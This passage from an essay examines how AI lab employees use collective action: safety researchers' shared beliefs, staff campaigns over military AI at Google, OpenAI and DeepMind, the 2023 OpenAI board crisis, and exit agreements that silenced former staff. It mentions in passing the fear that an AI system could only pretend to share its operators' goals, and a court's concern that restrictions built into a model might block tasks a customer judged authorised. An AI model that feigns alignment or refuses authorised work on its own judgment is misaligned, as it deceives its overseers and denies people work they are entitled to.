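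Chinese researchers publish at many of the same conferences as Western ones, so they can easily follow the safety literature. It is much less clear that they would join Western researchers in acting against a lab. Safety research is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to Transformer, friendships, romances and jobs overlap. A researcher in Beijing has fewer such ties and would find it harder to move to an American rival in protest. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by topic rather than by country, so their network does not show how closely Chinese and Western safety researchers collaborate.

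Chinese researchers might still help without joining a Western community. Cross recounts Emanuel Adler's study of American arms-control experts, a purely national group whose ideas contributed to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Separate Chinese and American communities with similar beliefs could each persuade their own government. But influence through the state would not help a researcher who wants to stop a release next week.

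Meta and xAI compete with the other American labs for many of the same people, but people with the same skills, and even the same intellectual origins, may not share the same norms. Émile Torres, a critic of the field, told Hendrix that xAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of the same techno-utopian ideas. Researchers at Meta who share Mark Zuckerberg's confidence in market pressure would see little need to impose a sanction themselves, but an employer's opinion is a poor guide to what its staff think.

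Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. One of McLean's interviewees considered the misuse of such models the main existential threat. Belrose wanted more of them, so that a small elite would not control AI. Someone who thinks publication makes the world safer will not penalise a developer for publishing. Resigning also gives researchers much less leverage once the weights are public, because other people can continue the work.

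### The objection that this is a movement or a funded network

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that the field's backers were using money to draw scientists and policy specialists into a particular ideology. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, an outlet it also funds. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for many of the programmes that train safety researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the field as a movement that raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

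Haas's definition answers part of this objection. He expects members to join groups that promote their shared values and to find moral support there for unpopular beliefs, which is compatible with having like-minded donors and colleagues. But members' policy aims must also come from their expert knowledge, as Cross emphasises, or they lose authority with the people they advise.

Funding makes it hard to judge whether AI researchers' shared beliefs are sincere. Grant recipients may lose their income and some of their friends if they decide that the risk of catastrophe is small, so their continued warnings are weaker evidence of conviction. Shared beliefs and career interests mostly align at donor-funded non-profits, but they can conflict at frontier labs, where a researcher who objects may lose a well-paid job. A warning from such a researcher is therefore better evidence of conviction.

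Safety researchers criticise their own field. McLean's interviewees complained that it was too insular and relied too much on theory. Safety researchers can also revise their methods. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the most popular line of research among the interviewees, but Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work on it.

Haas's test, however, is whether members withdraw a warning when evidence undermines the beliefs behind it. Turner thought evidence had already undermined one assumption in the takeover story, that AI systems would take instructions too literally. Seven other interviewees still accepted the story to some degree. They may have been stubborn or had a different reason for concern, such as the possibility that a system would only pretend to share its operators' goals. Telling which would require knowing what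 evidence they had agreed beforehand would change their minds.

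## Staff campaigns over military AI, 2018 to 2026

In the earlier example, 50 safety researchers needed help from more than 100 colleagues to impose a large enough sanction. A norm against certain military uses of AI has attracted that kind of wider support. Thousands of Google employees defended one version of it in 2018, and employees of Google and OpenAI together defended a narrower version in 2026. The norm concerns what customers do with AI rather than whether a model is safe to release, but competition is again an obstacle, because a rival can take any contract the employees' own company turns down.

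### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that applied AI to footage from surveillance drones. After reports that Google was contributing, employees including senior engineers wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", they wrote in the letter, which Common Dreams (2018) quoted in early April. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against future military work.

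The signatories expected managers to reply that Microsoft and Amazon were doing such work too. They answered that this made the contract no less risky for Google, because its history, its motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. In terms of the earlier game, they were disputing the payoffs. If the contract would damage Google's reputation whatever its rivals did, Google should refuse it. That was a sensible argument to make to Google's managers, but it gave Amazon's engineers no reason to refuse the same work. Fortune (2018) reported that other tech workers addressed a broader petition to Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

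By May 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees had signed the internal petition. That month, Gizmodo (2018) reported what it called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* reported more than 4,000 signatures and around a dozen resignations. One person who left told Gizmodo they had been "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Researchers outside Google, including Peter Asaro, published a letter supporting the protesters.

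Google said the contract was only a test and covered unclassified images. Its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Google nevertheless decided not to renew the contract and left the project in 2019. On 7 June 2018 it published AI principles. It pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military, as an outside signatory noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018).

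The staff had opposed Google taking any part in the business of war, but the pledge covered only weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. If Maven was as harmless as Google claimed, the principles would have allowed it. The protesters had stopped one contract, which Google could probably give up easily because it was still a test. The new policy left the company free to accept others.

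### How the norm weakened at Google

Maven continued after Google left because other contractors carried on the work. By 2026 the American military had reportedly used the system for targeting in its war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The protesters had kept their own employer out of the project, but they had no influence over companies whose staff did not object.

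In 2021 Google signed a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Employees protested against the programme, a joint effort with Amazon called Project Nimbus, and some held sit-ins in 2024. Google fired protesters in the United States, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

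Staff now knew they could be fired for joining a protest. Dismissals probably reduce the share of staff who act, but they also publicise the dispute. Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind in London, first learned of Nimbus because Google had fired people over it. She later helped organise her colleagues before resigning in October 2026.

In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Staff had obtained the pledge but no independent body to enforce it, so managers could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

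### Anthropic's refusal and the supply chain designation

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports that Anthropic had raised these concerns after the American military used its technology in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

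On 26 February Dario Amodei said that Anthropic could not comply with the Pentagon's request but would keep negotiating. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that a senior defence official accused the company of putting American safety at risk. The Trump administration then told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". This label lets the department remove Claude, Anthropic's model, from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

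Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In the second case, which concerned a different rule, an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

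The judges in Washington split two to one, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. He cited Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into the model. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it was considering further review.

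By this reasoning, a safeguard inside a model can count against its developer even if the developer is sincere. Another lab that sold the Pentagon a model with similar restrictions would presumably run the same risk.

The designation also changes the incentives of a lab whose researchers are threatening a sanction. If "racing" in the earlier game means accepting the Pentagon's terms and "holding back" means refusing them, a sanction of 1.6 from researchers makes refusing better by 0.6 whatever the rival does. But if the government imposes a loss of more than 0.6 on any lab that refuses, the lab does better by accepting, so a government can cancel the effect of the researchers' sanction with a smaller one. Anthropic refused anyway. Its managers may have valued the two limits for their own sake, or expected to lose more staff and customers by giving in.

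### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The day after Amodei's statement, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter to their leaders. It asked them to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anthropic had set the same two limits.

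The Pentagon was by then negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Decoder reported an early count of 175 Google and nearly 50 OpenAI signatories to an open letter urging limits. By 28 February, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

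The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes their next sentence: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The signatories meant the letter to provide that information.

A public list of names can coordinate a refusal better than private conversations. Suppose 300 researchers would refuse to work on a surveillance contract, but each would do so only if at least 200 others did too, because a company can easily dismiss one person. If each thinks that hardly anyone agrees, nobody refuses. Telling each researcher privately about the other 299 might not be enough, because each would still wonder whether the others had heard. With a public list, every signatory sees the names and knows that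 the rest can see them too. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Whether such knowledge also helps the companies depends on what their managers want. Suppose that each company would most like both to refuse, and would least like to refuse alone. For illustration, let joint refusal be worth 4 to each, accepting while the other refuses 3, joint acceptance 2, and refusing alone 1. If q is the probability that the rival will refuse, the expected payoffs are:

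Refuse: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Accept: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

A company does better to refuse when q, the probability that the other company refuses, is above one half. A negotiator who talks to the companies separately can get both to accept by persuading each that the other will probably give in, even though both would rather refuse together. This tactic fails if each company has credible information about what the other will do.

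In a prisoner's dilemma, managers would accept even if they knew exactly where everyone stood. The signatories' claim that the strategy depends on ignorance is therefore correct only if their managers preferred a joint refusal. A list of employees also shows what employees think, so it reassures the other company's managers only if they believe those employees can influence their own bosses.

The cooperation continued after the letter. Employees of both companies filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in court. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics. At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits that Anthropic wanted. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

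Groups of workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft went further and published a parallel letter demanding openness about contracts with the agencies carrying out President Trump's deportations. This brought in staff at two more large contractors, but it also asked signatories to agree on immigration enforcement. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked only for two limits, which people with different politics could support.

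### What OpenAI and Google agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, according to WrittenlyHub. Google followed in April, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign. Google said it was "proud" to support national security. The Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, including Google, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Mint reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms comparable to Google's.

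These agreements permit "any lawful use". Engadget, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that they also exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". As written, these terms are close to what the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" had requested. But the companies have no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions about how to use their technology, so Google has no contractual power to overrule an official who decides that the oversight of a particular weapon is appropriate.

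Anthropic's restrictions work differently because they are partly built into the model, which may decline a forbidden task regardless of what an official thinks of it. The Washington court treated this feature as grounds for the Pentagon's fear. Anthropic and the Pentagon may therefore have been closer on which uses to forbid than on who would enforce the ban.

The letter did not prevent either deal, and it is hard to tell whether it influenced the wording. The companies could have included the two exclusions to satisfy their staff, to answer public criticism, or because the Pentagon did not mind them in this form. The petition within Google drew about 15 per cent as many signatures as the one against Maven. Fear of dismissal after 2024, a change in opinion, or a change in who works at Google may each explain part of the drop.

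Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018, when it was giving up a test. In 2026 it would have given up classified work that at least six other companies were accepting, weeks after the government had shown what it would do to a lab that refused.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff in DeepMind's London office responded to the Pentagon negotiations by turning to trade unions. DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would give unions the right to bargain with the company for staff. Engadget reports that the vote took place in April, but the union says it was in May. On 5 May the employees wrote to management asking them to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 people.

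The 98 per cent figure shows that union members were nearly unanimous, but it is weak evidence of what everyone else in the office thought. A DeepMind spokesperson made a similar point, saying that at this stage there had been "no vote to unionise".

The organisers had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries;
- the return of the abandoned pledge on weapons and surveillance;
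- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

An oversight body would address the weakness of the 2018 pledge if managers could not abolish the body as easily as they deleted the pledge. The right of refusal would protect people who object without requiring them to resign.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that the campaign might include "research strikes", in which participants would stay in their jobs but abstain from work likely to bring significant improvements to core products such as Gemini. In Hirschman's terms, this falls between exit and voice, because the company loses some of its researchers' most valuable work while the objectors stay. A strike would hurt Google's future products more than its current military contracts, since the Pentagon could keep using existing models. If only DeepMind's staff took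 part, much of the benefit would go to OpenAI, which has a similar agreement with the Pentagon.

Muvija M (2026) reported on 20 May, in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer gave the parties 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can compel an employer to recognise a union. New legislation had just made that route easier. Both unions had already made an application about Google UK, which is the subject of the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal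 ballot within months.

That ballot had not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that about 1,200 employees would vote soon, and that the unions would win recognition if yes votes outnumbered no votes. The organisers hoped that over half the office would take part. A high turnout would matter beyond its legal effect because managers could use it to gauge how many people might join a strike.

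Steinhorn writes sympathetically about the campaign and relies mainly on its supporters, who describe managers as "timid" and worried about losing staff. The supporters also report that managers say employees may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Google's statement in May likewise described the request as one for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday". If that position holds, winning recognition in the ballot would not oblige Google to discuss its agreement with the Pentagon. The right to refuse certain tasks may be easier to bring into negotiations because it concerns an employee's own duties.

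Even without the power to bargain over contracts, a recognised union would help members find one another and coordinate. Liguori regretted that staff had relied on petitions. "We should have gone on strike this year", she said after resigning, though she told Steinhorn she was not claiming a strike was close. According to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026), Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

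Some supporters hope that staff at other labs will form unions too, but those unions would not necessarily enforce the same norms. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. Liguori thinks that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for what people are choosing to do with AI now. Much the same disagreement divides safety researchers from many AI ethics researchers, and it could make it harder for staff at different labs to agree on what to strike over.

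### Whether employees should decide military policy

Voters can remove a government that misuses its armed forces, but they have no such power over Google's engineers. If a few thousand employees could decide which lawful military tools a country may have, they would be overruling officials who answer to the public and may have intelligence the employees lack. The objection is stronger against staff in London, many of whom presumably cannot vote in the countries whose armies they want to restrict. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have been making a related objection in March when he criticised decisions made out of dislike for whoever is in power. Fortune read the remark as a veiled reply to Amodei.

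Some of the DeepMind organisers' reasons are open to that criticism. They called the Pentagon "not a responsible partner", citing the government's "capricious Iran war" and its feud with Anthropic. That is a judgement on one administration, and another group of employees could use the same reasoning to obstruct a government the organisers support.

The employees' case is stronger on the two uses that the joint letter opposed, mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. Mass surveillance can intimidate the journalists, protesters and opposition politicians voters rely on to hold a government to account, so respect for elections is a poor reason to help with it. Human oversight of weapons keeps a person accountable for each decision to kill. An "any lawful use" standard protects the public only as well as the law does, and legislators may not yet have considered what AI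 makes possible. Liguori objects to military use "without red lines" and argues that regulation will fail unless the people who build the systems can speak about them. On that view, employees who speak out inform public decisions rather than replace them.

Employees can also argue that they are only withholding their own work. A government has authority to decide what its army does, but this does not oblige any particular engineer to help. A right of moral refusal would still let Google give the task to someone willing, and the Pentagon could find other suppliers, as it did after Google left Maven.

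This defence weakens as a campaign succeeds. If every leading lab kept the norm, the government would have no comparable supplier, and the employees' refusal would work much like a veto. Supporters of a joint refusal therefore need to show that the particular use they oppose is wrong. That seems feasible for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens, but much harder for the DeepMind organisers' demand to end all American military use, because that demand would also cover administrative work and defence against attack.

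## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 almost everyone who worked at OpenAI threatened to leave, and within two days they got most of what they wanted. None of the campaigns over military AI had nearly as much support. But the OpenAI staff defeated the directors of a nonprofit, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The independent directors held no shares. One of them, Tasha McCauley, later testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in about $13 billion but had no seat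 on the board.

### Five days in November

Four directors decided to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They told him at noon in California on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he quit that day, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers.

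Much of the rest came out in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, many of them exhibits that Musk's side had chosen to support its claims. Microsoft had learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity (shares they had been promised but did not yet own). According to Farnam Street, Brockman has described designing a separate backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house the morning after the firing.

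On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

About 500 employees signed the staff letter when it began circulating on Monday, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day. Other reports put it at about 95 per cent. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

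The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where they had been assured of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They would do this "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever, one of the directors the letter asked to resign, also signed it.

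Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board was technology executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since D'Angelo kept his seat and neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined the board at that stage.

### Why the threat was credible

Unlike a researcher who resigns alone, those who signed the November 2023 letter could expect to keep a salary and most of their colleagues if they left. Each new signature made signing safer and refusing less attractive, since anyone who stayed might be working in a company that most of the staff had left. Numbers also protected the signatories of the 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees, but nobody had offered them new jobs.

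Microsoft was also unusually well placed to use the people it hired, because it already ran OpenAI's computing and held a commercial licence to its technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft would still have had its position in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded. The directors would have kept control of a company with hardly anyone left who could run or improve its models.

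The board of an ordinary company would have feared the loss of value, but OpenAI's independent directors had no shares to lose. According to the signatories, they had told senior managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was defensible, because the mission concerns humanity and the company is only a means to it. But the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, for shareholders and with no nonprofit board above them, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. Sutskever gave a similar reason, testifying that he supported Altman's return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*.

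Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's case that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Nadella called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", though he preferred it to seeing them join a competitor. If many signatories felt as Campbell did, the threat was partly a bluff, but the directors could have found that out only by risking the company.

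*OpenAI is a threat to labor*, a commentary from the Boston radio station WBUR, doubts that the board would have reversed itself without the letter. That seems right, but the letter relied on Microsoft's offer, and Microsoft gained from the result. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described this input as suggestions. Either way, the staff's threat had given OpenAI's largest investor a say in who would sit on a board meant to be independent of investors.

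### Money, loyalty, peer pressure and the board's silence

Many employees stood to lose money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, three times its valuation that April. The day after the firing, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in The Information article *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell told the publication that they now expected no sale or a lower price. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put it at up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If current staff had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The true average was probably lower, because former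 employees and outside investors could sell too.

Microsoft's readiness to match unvested equity would have reduced the financial loss from leaving. It would not obviously have helped people who already owned OpenAI shares, and they had good reason to prefer Altman's return to a move. Financial interest therefore explains the demand for his return rather well, but it explains what employees did over the first weekend less well. Before Microsoft had made any public offer, its chief technology officer wrote that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". They were risking the share sale with nothing certain to replace it, although some may have thought that threatening to resign was the best way to save it.

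The same email is the best evidence for loyalty. A signature on Monday's letter is much weaker evidence, because some of those who defended the company distrusted Altman even though they wanted him back. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Murati posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", yet she had earlier expressed doubts about Altman to board members. In 2026 she testified that he had been "creating chaos" and would tell different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever may also have had a financial motive alongside any institutional one, since his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified.

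Peer pressure is harder to establish. The list grew by 200 names within hours, which could reflect pressure from colleagues or just people waking up and reading their messages. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she was one of the people the callers were supposedly accusing. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. More than nine in ten employees were on the public list, so a missing name was easy to notice.

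The last explanation is that the directors never made their case. Signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS, and Nadella testified more than two years later that he "never got clarity". Yet the directors had examples. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He had also not told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

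A pattern is hard to explain in a press release, and the directors may have wanted to protect people who had complained to them. Still, if employees had heard on Friday that the chief executive had misinformed the board about a safety review, they could have weighed that against the share sale. Sutskever himself criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

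This silence probably hurt the board most among people who cared about safety, since they were the most likely to take its side. About 23 employees had not signed by Monday night. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four who appear not to have signed: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, who worked on controlling future AI systems, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy. All four had left the company by the following May. These names suggest that safety staff were less willing to sign, but they are only four of about 23, and safety staff were clearly divided. Campbell signed, as did Sutskever, who led the safety team on which Aschenbrenner and Leike worked. Leike did not sign but still called on the directors to resign, so even someone unwilling to demand Altman's return could conclude that the board had failed.

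### When leverage works against oversight

Both sides claimed to be defending the mission. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that managers had told the directors that resigning "would best serve our mission", and that the signatories repeated this in their letter. If the staff were enforcing a norm, it was that directors should not remove a leader and endanger the company without explaining why. This is reasonable to expect of a board, but it is not a safety norm. The signatories did not ask OpenAI to test its models more carefully or release them more slowly.

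The letter's connection to safety is indirect. Directors who receive false information cannot tell whether a lab is following its own safety rules, and McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If she was right, the staff drove out most of the people who had the formal power to act on the problem and were willing to use it. But the board had not fired Altman over a particular safety decision, so it would be unfair to call the letter a vote against safety.

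Whether the directors were right to remove Altman has never been settled. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, notes that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's case found for OpenAI because he had sued too late, which left the question open.

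OpenAI's nonprofit board can still dismiss a chief executive, and it now has a safety committee with its own chair. But its members know what happened to their predecessors. Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience". A future board could improve its chances of making a dismissal last by publishing its reasons and winning over senior researchers beforehand. The 2023 directors told Murati, whom they were relying on to run the company, only the night before the dismissal.

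A regulator would be harder to defeat this way. The board had authority only over OpenAI, so the staff could escape it by moving to Microsoft. A law that covered both companies would still apply to them there, much as the Montreal Protocol left CFC producers with few places to relocate.

The episode only partly supports the claim, often drawn from it, that AI researchers could stop a lab if they chose to. In the earlier formula, L is what a lab loses if all its researchers act, and at OpenAI in 2023 that was close to everything. But the episode is little evidence about s, the fraction who would act for the sake of safety, because these employees were protecting their own shares and had an investor's support and jobs waiting. If the same 747 people had demanded a six-month delay for further tests, the delay might well have lowered the price of their shares, and Microsoft would have had little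 reason to help. Moving to another company would have served their purpose only if it accepted the same delay.

Smaller groups have left OpenAI with safety in mind, and their departures did not slow the competition. Several employees left around 2021, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who founded Anthropic. Sutskever left in 2024 and started another lab. Each time, OpenAI lost valued researchers to a new competitor.

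## Non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

People who leave a lab over safety know things its managers may prefer to keep quiet. If they speak, researchers elsewhere can learn that the lab has broken a norm, which raises p, the chance of discovery in the earlier formula. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

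By mid-May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. At least five had belonged to Superalignment, the safety team that Jan Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 17 May OpenAI said it was closing the team and spreading its work across the company's other research.

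Not all of the eight are known to have left in protest. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. William Saunders, another member, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a compilation of reports and posts about the departures. Daniel Kokotajlo said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time anyone built artificial general intelligence.

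### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, as they worked. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Vox later obtained a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity.

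Under OpenAI's terms, departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement would lose pay they had already earned. Employers normally offer extra money for such an agreement, so someone who declines is no worse off than before, but OpenAI offered nothing extra. The agreement also had no end date, so someone who signed could still lose that pay for criticizing the company years later.

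The agreement was more effective because those who signed it could not mention it. Staff who had not yet resigned could not easily learn what they would have to sign. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because he had no complaint or because he had signed the agreement. Saunders's "no comment" is consistent with either explanation, though in June he signed a public letter about the industry's risks.

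Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values his equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, refusing could have left the family with about $350,000. Few people will enforce a norm if doing so means accepting losses of that size.

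Sam Altman replied within a day or so of the first report, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then found his signature on papers giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read everything he signed, but the papers make it harder to accept that he did not know about the provision.

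OpenAI soon sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes. In it, the company promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not the recipient had signed the agreement, and not to enforce the ban on criticism. A spokesperson said OpenAI would drop the ban from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from it. Kokotajlo, who had been willing to lose his equity, could therefore keep it.

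OpenAI never carried out the threat, but this is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because the company had no reason to take anything back if most people signed and stayed silent. It also changed its terms only because of publicity, which required someone to speak out first. And its promise covers only "standard" paperwork, so it could still include a similar ban in a settlement it negotiates with one person.

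### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The table sorts the signatories by the first employer listed beside each name.

| | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
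|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
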